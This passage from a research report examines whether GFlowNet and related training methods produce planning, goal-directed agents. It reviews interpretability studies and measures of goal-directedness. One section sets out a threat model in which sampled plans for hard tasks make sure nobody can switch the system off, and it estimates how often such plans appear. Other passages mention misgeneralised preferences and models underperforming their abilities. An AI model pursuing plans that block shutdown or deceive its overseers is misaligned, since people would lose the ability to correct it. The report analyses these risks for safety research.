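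The distribution Leela learned to match came from a program that looks ahead, so Leela may look ahead only because it learned to imitate that program. The earlier network had also improved by playing against itself, which is a form of reinforcement learning. The layers that choose the move also feed a second output, trained to predict who would win. Leela therefore shows that a network can learn to look ahead by matching a distribution, but not that it would do so if the distribution had nothing to do with planning.

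Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, took imitation further. They collected 10 million human games and had Stockfish, another chess engine that searches, estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. This gave them 15 billion labelled examples. Their largest network, with 270 million parameters, learned to predict the labels and plays whichever move it scores highest. It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess. They also compared it with other networks playing without search:

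| Network | Source of training data | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest | Stockfish's estimates for human games | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela, move-choosing output only | Search during self-play | 2292 | 88.6% |
| AlphaZero, move-choosing output only | Search during self-play | 1777 | 56.1% |

Ruoss and colleagues shuffled the positions, so their network never trained on a whole game or received a delayed reward. It still matched Leela's network in strength. However, each label already contained the result of looking ahead. The study measured skill, not internal computation, and a network can choose a strong move from an accurate stored estimate without looking ahead. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the network may look ahead as Leela does, since the two are similar in design and strength, but that remains a guess.

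Ruoss and colleagues classify Leela's network as trained by reinforcement learning, while Jenner and colleagues call its training supervised. Both descriptions are reasonable, which shows how hard it is to sort real networks by training method.

### Language models that learned by prediction

Training a language model to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, can also teach it to prepare for later tokens. Later predictions can use the activations from earlier positions, so training can adjust the earlier computation to make those predictions more accurate.

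Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguished two reasons why a network's activations might help with later tokens, which they called pre-caching and breadcrumbs. In pre-caching, the network computes something it doesn't need for the present token because it may help with later ones. In breadcrumbs, the computation that is best for the present token also happens to help later. They compared ordinary training with "myopic" training, which prevents errors at later positions from adjusting the computation at earlier ones. If ordinary training gives much better predictions, pre-caching must account for some of the improvement.

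The first experiment used an artificial task that rewards preparation. The network receives a stream of random numbers and usually repeats the current one, but occasionally it must output a sum calculated from the sines of the previous ten. Computing ten sines at once is hard for a small network, so it helps to compute each one in advance. When 30 percent of positions required the sum, the error was 0.003 with ordinary training and 1.03 with myopic training, hardly better than the 1.26 for always answering zero. Probes confirmed that the ordinary network was computing the sines early, even when only 1 percent of positions required the sum and about nine in ten of the stored sines were never needed.

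Pre-caching had a much smaller effect on real text. A model of GPT-2's size had a prediction error of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. When Wu and colleagues prevented the model from using any earlier text, the error was 5.33. Pre-caching therefore accounted for only about 6 percent of the benefit of context. In another family of models, with up to 2.8 billion parameters, the effect grew with model size.

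Later work on ordinary text mostly agrees. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) found that the Gemma 2 features that best predict later tokens are mainly those that also help predict the current one, as the breadcrumbs explanation implies. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) tested three models and found that, by eight tokens ahead, probes did no better than guessing from token frequency.

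Poetry is different, because a rhyme constrains the words before it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), an article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. In one case, features for the word "rabbit" became active at the end of the first line, before the model began the second. These features influenced the words leading up to the rhyme, such as the "like" in a comparison. Suppressing them made the model prepare for "habit" instead. In a sample of 25 poems, the researchers activated features for either "rabbit" or "green" at the same point, and the model ended its line with the chosen word 70 percent of the time.

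This passes both tests for a plan, though the plan is short. Most of the model's training was text prediction, but Anthropic also trains its chat models by reinforcement learning, so the experiment cannot show which stage produced the planning. Repeating it on the same model before reinforcement learning would help settle this.

### What researchers have found inside GFlowNets

Only one study appears to have examined a GFlowNet's activations closely, and it did not look for plans. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2025) studied SynFlowNet, which builds molecules from purchasable ingredients using known chemical reactions. The reward was a standard score for how much a molecule resembles a drug. They trained probes on activations for 32,054 molecules to predict eleven properties, including size, polarity and drug-likeness.

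The probes worked well on the trained network, but almost as well on an untrained network of the same design. For drug-likeness, the trained network's activations explained 58.6 percent of the variation between molecules, compared with 58.1 percent for the untrained network's. Without this control, the results would have suggested that the GFlowNet had learned a good deal of chemistry. Training must have changed something, because only the trained network builds high-scoring molecules, but these probes could not detect the change.

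All eleven properties describe the current molecule, not future steps. A S and colleagues acknowledge that none of their probes tests how the network chooses its steps. They also could not edit the network's activations and see what it built, because the trained weights no longer exist. They call the interpretability of GFlowNets "largely unexplored". *GFlowState* (Holeczek, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer tool that displays the objects and building sequences a GFlowNet produces during training, but not its activations.

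To test directly whether planning depends on the training method, researchers could train Guez and colleagues' Sokoban network as a GFlowNet, using trajectory balance, and then apply the probes and edits that Bush and colleagues used. Every move in Sokoban has a known result, so the network could learn to sample solutions to a level in proportion to a reward. A typical GFlowNet has no memory apart from the partly built object, but it could still look ahead, since Leela's network does so in one pass from a single position.

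An accurate sampler should plan somewhat differently, however. When two routes are equally good, the reinforcement-learned network suppresses one before the player moves. A GFlowNet has to take each route half the time, so it must keep both open until a random draw selects the next move. Before the draw, researchers could not use a probe to predict which route the player will take. They would have to look for several possible sequences of moves and their probabilities. If they looked only for a single plan, they could wrongly conclude that the GFlowNet does not look ahead.

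### Task and training method

Wu and colleagues' artificial task shows that a network can learn to prepare for the future without reinforcement learning or labels from a search program. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) gives further evidence that the task matters. Its models learned to predict tokens in two kinds of data. On strings from a formal grammar, their internal computation mostly concerned the next few tokens. On path-finding problems, it contained much more information about distant tokens, whether the models had trained to predict one token at a time or several.

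Supervised training on example plans can also teach a network to produce good plans. Most of the language models trained this way in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) produced nearly optimal plans for new problems of the same kind. Probes could read from the models' activations whether an action was allowed, which a planner needs to know but which is not itself a plan.

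Conversely, reinforcement learning does not guarantee a long plan that probes can read. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) probed GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model trained partly with reinforcement learning, on a navigation task with four possible moves. The best probe identified the next move 66 percent of the time, but the best result for predicting all of the next five moves was 7 percent. Getting all five right is hard. Guessing would succeed about once in a thousand attempts, and a probe with an independent 66 percent chance on each move would succeed only 13 percent of the time. Still, the probes recovered much less of a plan than the 50 steps that Taufeeque and colleagues could read in the Sokoban network.

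Training can still affect whether a network plans. In the experiments by Wu and colleagues, ordinary and myopic training used the same data and the same type of network, but only ordinary training taught the network to prepare, because it used later errors to adjust earlier computation. GFlowNet training also has this feature, which myopic training lacks, since its losses use the final reward to adjust the early steps.

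There is also some evidence that reinforcement learning changes how language models represent the future. A 2024 study by Li and colleagues, cited in *ParaScopes* (2025), found this effect for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which also made the models' writing more structured.

Ideally, we would compare identical networks that learned the same behaviour by different methods. *Modeling and Understanding Neural Weights of Humanoid Policies with Diffusion* (2026) comes closest, though it concerns robot movement and not planning. For each of several motions, it compares 50 networks trained by reinforcement learning with 50 trained to imitate them. The first-layer weights showed nearly the same pattern in both groups. But the imitators began from the same initial weights as the networks they copied, which could account for much of the similarity.

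GFlowNet training should be able to produce look-ahead where the task rewards it. Reinforcement learning produced a planner in the Sokoban network using only rewards, and GFlowNet losses are closely related to reinforcement learning.

### From planning to goals

Taufeeque and colleagues argued in 2025 that their Sokoban network is a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues goals of its own through internal reasoning. The term fairly describes the network's behavior in the game, where it selects moves to get boxes onto targets, but its plans concern nothing beyond the grid. After training it only on 10-by-10 levels, the researchers got it to solve a 40-by-40 level by strengthening the weights that extend routes. Its goal on the larger level was still to put boxes on targets.

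Claude's planning of rhymes is even further from having a goal about the world. Choosing "rabbit" in advance favours one ending of a line over another, but the experiment gives no evidence that the choice depended on how the poem would affect a reader. Likewise, if a GFlowNet looked ahead while building an explanation of the wet grass, that would not show that its choices depended on how anyone would use the explanation.

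Even so, a planner can learn to favour something other than what its training rewarded. The Sokoban reward penalises every move, but the activations that represent routes do not encode their length. The network tends to take whichever route connects a box to a target first. This is usually the shorter one, but Taufeeque and colleagues used their knowledge of the mechanism to make the network take the longer of two. The difference is harmless here, as they point out, but nobody intended it.

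Training to match a distribution does not prevent such differences either. Sandmann and colleagues found thousands of chess puzzles in which one of the Leela network's middle layers favoured the winning move but its final output did not. The network still looked ahead normally in these positions, but its last layers shifted towards safer moves, often away from a winning sacrifice. The search that supplies the training targets gave the winning move 93 percent of its visits on average, so the network was not matching its target in these positions. Editing its activations to put less weight on the opponent's threats recovered 72 percent of the lost solutions.

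The network's preference for safe play was probably sensible in the positions it trained on, which rarely call for a brilliant sacrifice. In these puzzles the preference conflicts with the target, though it is not a goal about the world. A GFlowNet could similarly learn to favour familiar explanations, and keep favouring them in an unusual case where the evidence points to a strange one.

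## Can GFlowNet training produce an agent?

GFlowNet training can produce an agent if the reward requires one. Researchers have used GFlowNet losses to train networks that win board games, control simulated robots and carry out household tasks. They have used the same kind of losses to train samplers that only propose causal graphs or decision trees. The main difference is what the reward measures, which is the factor that should matter under the target thesis.

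### Samplers over graphs and trees

Tristan Deleu and co-workers describe their causal-graph sampler in *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks* (2022). Given a dataset D, the reward for a graph G is its prior probability times its likelihood:

$$R(G) = P(G)\,P(D \mid G)$$

What people later do with the graph has no effect on this number.

The sampler closely matched the exact posterior on problems with five variables, which allow only 29,281 graphs. It was less accurate on measurements of 11 proteins in immune cells. The score there measured how well the arrow probabilities picked out the arrows in a published graph, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The GFlowNet scored 0.70, a Markov chain method 0.67 and the exact posterior 0.82.

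The decision-tree sampler built by Mahfoud and colleagues has a similar reward. It multiplies the likelihood by e<sup>−βn</sup>, where n is the number of questions in the tree, so it favours short trees. This is a preference among outputs, and the sampler is useful without any preference among states of the world. When predicting diabetes from medical records, forests built from its samples were right 75.5 percent of the time for patients whose body mass index differed from the training data, compared with 63.7 percent for the best of seven other methods.

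When Mahfoud and colleagues wanted a single tree, they drew 1,000 and kept the one with the highest posterior probability. This procedure roughly maximizes how well the data and the prior support the tree, and nothing else. Concentrating the sampler's target distribution on the most probable trees does not make its outputs depend on their effects.

### When results depend on luck

A GFlowNet's building steps have known results, but an agent's actions often do not. Suppose the gardener's robot plants a seed that sprouts half the time, with a reward of 9 for a plant and 1 for bare soil. Under the usual target, a plant should result nine times out of ten, but no policy can achieve this because the robot can't control whether the seed sprouts.

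*Stochastic Generative Flow Networks* (2023) treats chance events as extra building steps whose probabilities the policy cannot change. A second network learns those probabilities from experience. However, Jiralerspong, Sun and colleagues (2023) point out in *Expected flow networks in stochastic environments and two-player zero-sum games* that the rewards may still specify a distribution that no policy can produce. The loss then cannot reach zero everywhere, and what the network learns depends on which sequences it is trained on.

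Their expected flow networks use a different rule. Where the network chooses, the flow through a state is still the sum of the flows through the next states. Where chance decides, it is their average:

$$F(s) = \sum_{s'} F(s') \;\text{ (network's choice)}, \qquad F(s) = \sum_{s'} P_{\text{env}}(s' \mid s)\, F(s') \;\text{ (chance)}$$

Planting the seed then has a flow of 9 × 1/2 + 1 × 1/2 = 5, so the robot would plant it as often as it would take an action with a guaranteed reward of 5. These equations always have a solution.

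Luck also misleads agents that learn by prediction. Such an agent learns from records of past behaviour to predict which action came before a given result. Its users then specify a good result, and it takes the action it predicts. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives an example in which the records contain three actions equally often. A safe action always yields a reward of 1. A gamble yields 1 half the time, but its losses bring its average down to −2.5. The third action never yields exactly 1. Of the records with a reward of 1, two thirds show the safe action and one third the gamble. An agent asked for a reward of 1 imitates these records, so it gambles a third of the time and averages −0.17, however much data it has.

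The proposed remedy is to group the records in a way that luck cannot influence and have the agent aim for a group's average payoff. Against a partly random opponent in Connect Four, this raised the agent's best score from 0.80 to 0.99 out of 1.

*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) attributes these failures to a mismatch between the definition of success and how people judge the result. In the gambling example, success means receiving exactly 1, and imitation raises the chance of that from 1/2 to 5/6. An expected flow network with the same definition of success as its reward would also gamble a third of the time. Averaging over chance ensures that the training problem has a solution, but it does not correct a badly chosen reward.

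### Playing against an opponent

Jiralerspong and colleagues, who include Yoshua Bengio, then replaced chance with an opponent. Their adversarial flow network consists of two expected flow networks, each treating the other's moves as chance events. They proved that exactly one pair of policies solves both training problems. The networks learn by playing against each other, with a reward of e<sup>λ</sup> for a win, 1 for a draw and e<sup>−λ</sup> for a loss. Raising λ makes the target distribution favor wins more strongly, much as raising the reward exponent does.

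With these rewards alone, a network sometimes passed up an immediate win. A move's flow is the sum of the rewards of all its continuations, so a move that leaves five ways to win later can have five times the flow of a move that wins at once. The researchers had not designed this preference for keeping options open, and they removed it by dividing the reward by the number of moves available at each of the player's turns.

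The test game was Connect-4, where players drop tokens into a grid and try to line up four. The main opponent was an open-source implementation of AlphaZero, a program that combines reinforcement learning with tree search. The table gives the flow network's scores out of 50 against the version with search. The Elo ratings come from the whole tournament, with a random player set at 0.

| λ | Score moving first | Score moving second | Elo rating |
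|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32.8 | 41.2 | 1191 |
| 10 | 46.2 | 49.2 | 1700 |
| 15 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 1835 |

This AlphaZero was not a strong opponent. It ran only 25 search iterations, and without search it lost 8.4 points out of 50 to a random player that moved first. Comparing the flow network's moves with those of a perfect Connect-4 solver is more informative. After three hours of training on one graphics processor, the network chose the best move in more than 80 percent of positions.

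The network sampled its moves in training, but in the tournament it always played the move to which it assigned the highest probability, so the tested player was not a proportional sampler. It used no search during play, so its strength came from what it had learned. That might include some internal look-ahead, but the study did not examine its activations.

A high λ can encourage risky play. At λ = 10, a win has a reward of about 22,000, a draw 1 and a loss almost nothing. A move that wins one time in a hundred and otherwise loses has an average reward of about 220, so the network would play it about 220 times as often as a move that guarantees a draw. Jiralerspong and colleagues suggest that overly risky play may explain why a λ of 15 did worse than a λ of 10 in tic-tac-toe.

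Fornasiere and colleagues call a chess engine goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, and the same is true of this network. It acts only on a grid of 42 squares, but an opponent is trying to stop it, and training selected for moves that win despite that opposition. The network learned this skill without a separate reinforcement learning method.

*A Theory of Multi-Agent Generative Flow Networks* (2025) extends flow networks to more general interactive settings. It also defines a "virtual reward" for a flow policy, equal to the flow into a state minus the flow out of it. A network's flows can therefore imply a reward even if nobody specified one.

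### Robots and household tasks

The paper that introduced relative trajectory balance, *Amortizing intractable inference in diffusion models for vision, language, and control* (2024), used the loss to control simulated running and hopping robots. The researchers started with a diffusion model μ that imitated recorded actions. They then trained it towards the target

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) \propto \mu(a \mid s)\, e^{\beta Q(s, a)}$$

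where Q(s, a) estimates the total future reward after taking action a in state s. The table averages their results over three robot bodies, on a scale where an expert scores about 100. The rival methods all use reinforcement learning except imitation.

| Method | Expert and half-trained data | Half-trained data | Data from earlier training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 71.7 | 56.9 | 26.9 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 95.9 | 64.0 | 70.9 |
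| Diffusion Q-learning | 105.5 | 72.7 | 80.8 |
| QGPO | 104.1 | 79.4 | 76.3 |
| Relative trajectory balance | 93.7 | 74.6 | 80.7 |

The paper reports that its method matches the state of the art. That claim is fair for the data from earlier training but somewhat overstated for the data that include an expert's runs.

This result is weaker evidence about GFlowNets than the game player is, because Q came from implicit Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method. The GFlowNet loss taught the model to generate one action at a time, and Q supplied the information about later consequences. Calling the loss reinforcement learning would be equally accurate, since Deleu and colleagues proved it equivalent to Trust-PCL.

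Kang, Sachdeva and colleagues (2025), in *GFlowVLM*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters that takes images and text as input. In NumberLine, it moves a number up or down until it matches another. In Blackjack, it decides whether to draw a card. In ALFWorld, a simulated home, it carries out instructions such as heating an object and putting it away. The model writes out its reasoning before each action, and the action takes effect immediately. The table shows success rates in percent, with subtrajectory balance as the GFlowNet loss:

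| Training | NumberLine | NumberLine, larger numbers | Blackjack | ALFWorld | ALFWorld, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 24.8 | 0.0 | 23.1 | 17.1 | 3.3 |
| PPO | 90.3 | 4.4 | 41.0 | 22.1 | 6.1 |
| GFlowNet | 100.0 | 7.0 | 41.7 | 26.1 | 12.3 |

The ALFWorld gains are the most relevant, because the tasks require long sequences of actions and both methods had essentially the same reward. The rewards differed in the card and number games. When Kang and colleagues gave PPO the GFlowNet's reward, PPO's NumberLine score fell to 34.8 percent. The Blackjack gain is tiny, and the GFlowNet method did not use the averaging rule that expected flow networks apply to chance events.

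A model that sampled outcomes in proportion to their reward would not be expected to get a perfect score on NumberLine, as the tested model did. Reaching the right number earns 100 and stopping one short earns 50. Every route to the right number passes through a neighbouring number where the model could have stopped, so a proportional sampler would succeed at most two thirds of the time. The tested model evidently did not sample in proportion to the stated reward, and its behaviour was closer to maximizing. This could be because of the training, the way it chose its words or the way the game ended.

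*WINFlowNets* (2026) continues this line of work with a training method for robots whose conditions change, for instance after a hardware fault. The method is meant to avoid repeatedly retraining them.

### Plans sampled for success

A sampler might also output a complete plan and leave others to carry it out. According to a well-known argument from AI alignment research, such a plan may be unsafe even if the sampler has no goals of its own. The argument comes from *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), an essay by Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI.

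Bensinger imagines drawing a plan at random from all possible written plans, with shorter plans more likely. All we know about the plan is that it would achieve something far beyond present human ability, such as running a copy of a human brain at high speed. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* concludes that carrying it out would very probably kill everyone. Hard goals take great capability, and a plan is more likely to succeed if it also gathers resources and removes whatever might interfere, which puts people at risk because they use resources and can interfere. The danger thus comes from the plan and does not depend on whether the system that drew it wants anything.

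This describes a possible GFlowNet target. Let the reward for a plan be its prior probability multiplied by its chance of success. The sampler then draws from the posterior over plans, given that the plan works. Suppose that some plans for the gardener's robot begin by making sure that nobody can switch it off, and that these succeed 90 percent of the time. The table shows how often the sampler would propose one:

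| Chance that an ordinary plan succeeds | Share of samples, if the prior is 1 in 100 | Share of samples, if the prior is 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 1.1 percent | 0.0001 percent |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90 percent | 0.09 percent |
| 1 in a million | 99.99 percent | 47 percent |

For the easy task in the top row, proportional sampling is much safer than maximizing, because a maximizer would always choose the plan with a 90 percent chance over one with 80 percent. For hard tasks this advantage disappears, because most successful plans prevent interference.

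A plan does nothing until someone carries it out. Bensinger places the harm at "hitting a button to execute the plan", so people could read the plan first and reject it. The Connect-4 player and the ALFWorld model lack this safeguard because their actions take effect at once. But people usually ask for plans in order to use them, and a plan for something no human knows how to do may be too hard to check. The safeguard also depends on how the designers score plans. Training rewards persuading the reader if they score a plan by what happens after the reader sees it, but not if they score it by what would happen if someone followed it.

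It also matters where the plans come from. A sampler built on a language model would start with the kinds of plans people write, few of which involve killing everyone, rather than with everything that anyone could write. A commenter on *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* makes the related point that trained networks come from the simple solutions to a training problem and not from all solutions equally. The right-hand column of the table shows how much a prior favoring ordinary plans can help, and how that protection weakens as ordinary plans become less likely to work. Bensinger deliberately chose a hard example, so his conclusion does not carry over to a sampler with an easy task, such as planning a week's gardening.

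Designers could also condition on more than success, for instance by requiring that people remain able to stop the plan. They would then need to estimate reliably whether each plan meets the requirement, and errors would matter most on hard tasks, where few acceptable plans succeed.

### From a harmless target to a harmless sampler

The Connect-4 player shows that GFlowNet training can produce an agent. That network was rewarded for winning and plays to win, whereas the networks rewarded for fitting data propose graphs and trees. The target thesis predicts this difference, but none of these studies trained the same network under each reward.

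A harmless target would guarantee a harmless sampler if the sampler matched it perfectly, but trained samplers can miss their targets. The protein results fell well short of the exact posterior, and the NumberLine model's errors evidently favoured success. We do not know whether a large sampler of explanations would make errors that favour particular effects on the world.

Existing posterior samplers provide little evidence about whether GFlowNet training can produce an agent, because they are given so little information. The causal-graph network's input is a list of possible arrows and which of them are present. It includes nothing about the people who will read the graph, so the network could hardly learn to choose graphs for their effect on readers. The network may be harmless because of its training target or only because it lacks this information. A system like Scientist AI would need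 a great deal of information about people to explain the world, so a lack of information could not keep it harmless in the same way.

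## Would measures of goal-directedness tell the two apart?

Most measures of goal-directedness would distinguish a GFlowNet from a policy that simply maximizes its reward, but not from a soft reinforcement learner with the same target, because these measures depend only on behaviour and the GFlowNet and the soft learner behave identically. One criterion is based instead on how a system would change if its actions had different effects. Its result depends on what the reward measures, not on the training algorithm.

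### Predicting behaviour from a goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a number called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG measures how much better we predict a policy's actions when we assume that it pursues some utility than when we assume that it acts at random.

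To calculate it, we need to know how a system pursuing a utility U would behave. Assuming perfect pursuit would be too strict, since a clumsy agent can still have a goal. For every achievable level of average utility, MacDermott and colleagues therefore take the most random policy that reaches that level. In step-by-step problems like those in this report, these are the policies that soft reinforcement learning produces, one for each value of a rationality parameter β. At β = 0 the policy ignores U, and as β grows it comes closer to always taking the best action. If the policy π has n<sub>t</sub> options at step t, its score is

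$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \left(\log \pi_\beta(d_t \mid s_t) - \log \frac{1}{n_t}\right)\right]$$

Here d<sub>t</sub> is the choice that π makes in state s<sub>t</sub>, and π<sub>β</sub> is the soft-optimal policy for U. The score is in bits when the logarithms are base 2.

Suppose a mouse can see whether some cheese is to its left or right, and goes towards it 80 percent of the time. The best-fitting soft-optimal mouse does the same, and the MEG score is 0.28 bits. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 1 bit, and so does one that always runs away from it, because β can be negative. MEG measures how unlikely the behaviour is to be an accident, and a mouse that reliably avoids cheese is not doing so by accident.

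When the utility is unknown, MEG is the highest score over a class of candidate utilities, such as all those that depend on whether the mouse gets the cheese. A system scores zero for any utility it cannot affect.

MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid where an agent walks past a cliff to a goal while gusts of wind push it towards the edge. They first tested policies that moved at random with some probability and otherwise made the best move. As that probability rose from 10 to 90 percent, the score for the environment's own reward fell from 2.4 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits) to almost zero. When they used a neural network to find the best-fitting utility instead, the score fell from 26.1 to 0.09 nats.

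They then took optimal policies and made the goal wider, and therefore easier to reach:

| Width of goal | MEG for the true reward, in nats | MEG for the best utility found, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |

Their explanation is that reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence of purpose, although the score for the true reward rises slightly at the end. The scores in the other column stay high because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, which fits a utility that rewards only those squares. For the narrowest goal, the search found a utility that fits worse than the true reward. A perfect search would have found one that fits at least as well, so the scores for unknown utilities are only lower bounds.

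### Scoring the two-letter sampler

MacDermott and colleagues did not test a GFlowNet, but the two-letter example is small enough to score by hand. MEG is designed to detect soft optimization, and a perfectly trained GFlowNet is the soft-optimal policy for the corrected reward at β = 1, so one of the reference policies predicts it exactly. Its MEG is the KL divergence between its building sequences and those of a program that makes every choice by tossing a coin. No policy with the same probabilities could score higher.

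The coin-tossing program follows each of the four paths with probability 1/4. The GFlowNet follows "a, then stop" with probability 1/8, "b, then stop" with probability 3/8, and each path to {a,b} with probability 1/4. Its score is

$$\tfrac{1}{8}\log_2\tfrac{1/8}{1/4} + \tfrac{3}{8}\log_2\tfrac{3/8}{1/4} + 2 \times \tfrac{1}{4}\log_2\tfrac{1/4}{1/4} \approx 0.09 \text{ bits}$$

A policy that always ends at {a,b} and chooses the order at random is soft-optimal for a utility that favours {a,b}, with β infinite. It scores exactly 1 bit because it follows each of its two paths twice as often as the coin-tosser does. But we have to look for the right utility to get this score. Measured against the GFlowNet's corrected reward, which is highest for {b}, the same policy scores only about 0.02 bits.

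This calculation does not depend on how a network was trained, so one trained by path consistency learning would also score 0.09 bits if it had the same probabilities as the GFlowNet.

### How much of its ability a system uses

A clumsy system with a goal can score lower than a skilful one. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to remove the effect of skill by comparing a model's average return with what it could achieve if it made full use of its abilities:

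$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\text{actual return} - \text{return from random actions}}{\text{return at full capability} - \text{return from random actions}}$$

In one of their tasks, a language model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure them only with some error, but could repeat the measurements as often as it liked. The researchers separately tested how accurately each model could measure a block when that was its only task, and simulated the towers it would build if it always measured that well.

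Most of the eight models, all from early 2025 or before, performed below their own abilities. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only a step in a larger task. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped a little. The models ranked in roughly the same order across four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something about the models and not just the tasks.

If we apply this formula to the two-letter sampler, random building earns an average reward of 3, the GFlowNet earns 3.25, and the best possible policy earns 4. The GFlowNet therefore scores 0.25. The table compares the two measures, taking the best utility over finished objects for MEG and the original reward for GD:

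| Policy | MEG, in bits | GD |
|---|---|---|
| Random building | 0 | 0 |
| GFlowNet, reward exponent 1 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| GFlowNet, reward exponent 4 | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| GFlowNet, reward exponent 16 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Always {a,b}, in random order | 1 | 1 |
| Always {b} | 2 | 0 |

Both scores rise steadily with the exponent, so either would show that a GFlowNet with a low exponent is milder than a maximizer. But GD counts the sampler's variety as a failure to pursue the goal, even though its designers trained it to produce varied objects.

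The last row shows a problem with measuring only one goal. A policy that always produces {b} earns 3, no more than random building does, so its GD is zero. Yet the policy is fully predictable, and an ordinary reinforcement learner that maximized the corrected reward without the entropy term would adopt it. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they measure pursuit of the goal in the prompt and not of any other goal a model may have. MEG can detect the unexpected goal if the class of candidate utilities includes it. But MEG also gives {b} one bit more than {a,b} merely because there is only one way to build {b}.

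### Effects beyond the sampler's output

MacDermott and colleagues warn that any deterministic policy gets the highest possible score for goal-directedness towards its own actions, so we would learn little by measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes. The MEG scores in the table have this weakness, because the finished object is the sampler's own output.

In the wet-grass reading, suppose new evidence made it certain that the sprinkler alone was responsible. An accurate sampler would then always produce {b} and score 2 bits, the maximum. The original sampler scored 0.09 bits because the evidence was ambiguous, not because the sampler was less of an agent.

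A better choice is to measure goal-directedness towards something in the world. Suppose the gardener mends the sprinkler whenever an explanation blames it. The original sampler blames the sprinkler 7/8 of the time, compared with 3/4 for random building. Its MEG for getting the sprinkler mended is therefore

$$\tfrac{7}{8}\log_2\tfrac{7/8}{3/4} + \tfrac{1}{8}\log_2\tfrac{1/8}{1/4} \approx 0.07 \text{ bits}$$

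This is lower than 0.09. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a policy's score for a later effect cannot exceed its score for the variables through which the policy produces that effect. Only the finished explanation reaches the gardener, so the sampler's score for anything he does in response cannot exceed 0.09 bits.

But the score of 0.07 is above zero, even though the gardener's response played no part in training, because the evidence often leads the sampler to blame the sprinkler. A second sampler, trained to get the sprinkler mended, might give the same explanations equally often, and it would then get the same score. MEG therefore does not distinguish a sampler that follows the evidence from one trained to influence the gardener, which is the most important distinction for a safety assessment.

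### What if actions had different effects?

We could distinguish the two samplers by changing what the gardener does. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock can block a pipe very effectively, but it would not change its shape if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets prices to maximize profit would change them if its customers became more sensitive to price.

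To apply the definition, Kenton and colleagues separate ordinary variables, such as where a mouse goes and whether it finds cheese, from the mechanisms that relate them. In their example, the cheese is in the right-hand square 90 percent of the time. An experimenter changes this to 10 percent, gives the mouse enough trials to learn about the change, and checks whether it now prefers to go left. Their algorithms use a set of such experiments to identify which variables are decisions and which are the objectives those decisions serve.

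The answer often depends on whether we count the process that created a system as part of it. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will keep switching it on when the room is cold. But designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues draw the same distinction in reinforcement learning, where a trained policy with frozen weights is generally not an agent by their definition, but the system that includes its training is.

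A frozen GFlowNet is not an agent by this definition either. If someone swaps two wires in the gardener's robot so that instruction a does what b used to do, the sampler will still produce {a} one time in eight and {b} three times in eight.

If the designers measure the rewards again with the rewired robot and retrain the network, it will produce {a} three times in eight and {b} one time in eight. The robot's sampler together with its training is therefore an agent. If we change what the gardener does when he reads an explanation and retrain the wet-grass sampler on the same data, the rewards stay the same, and so do the probabilities. That sampler together with its training is therefore not an agent with respect to the gardener. Neither result would change if the designers used a soft reinforcement learning algorithm instead of trajectory balance. Of the measures discussed here, this one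 supports the target thesis most clearly.

However, whether the definition counts a system as an agent can depend on which part of the world we change. If we treated the building rules as part of the world and changed those instead, so that the step "add a" actually added b, the retrained wet-grass sampler would adapt. The same system would then be an agent with respect to unfinished explanations but not with respect to the gardener. MacDermott and colleagues object that the modeller decides which variables are mechanisms, and that the same causal model can contain an agent or not depending on that decision. The definition also gives a yes-or-no answer, whereas MEG gives a degree.

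Freezing the weights does not always prevent adaptation either. A large network that reads text can learn from its input that its actions now have different effects, and change its behaviour without retraining. A frozen sampler of explanations could do the same if its input described how people would use the explanations. We could test for this by changing that description while keeping the evidence fixed. If the facts in question do not depend on how people use an explanation, the sampler should give it the same probability. Bengio and colleagues (2026) state a related requirement as a symmetry, and concede that it is difficult to test from behaviour alone.

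### Counting the bits in a successful plan

In a November 2025 talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio also proposed a measure of agency. He calls a system agentic if it achieves its goals robustly, despite chance and even opponents, and he scores agency by the number of bits needed to specify actions that succeed.

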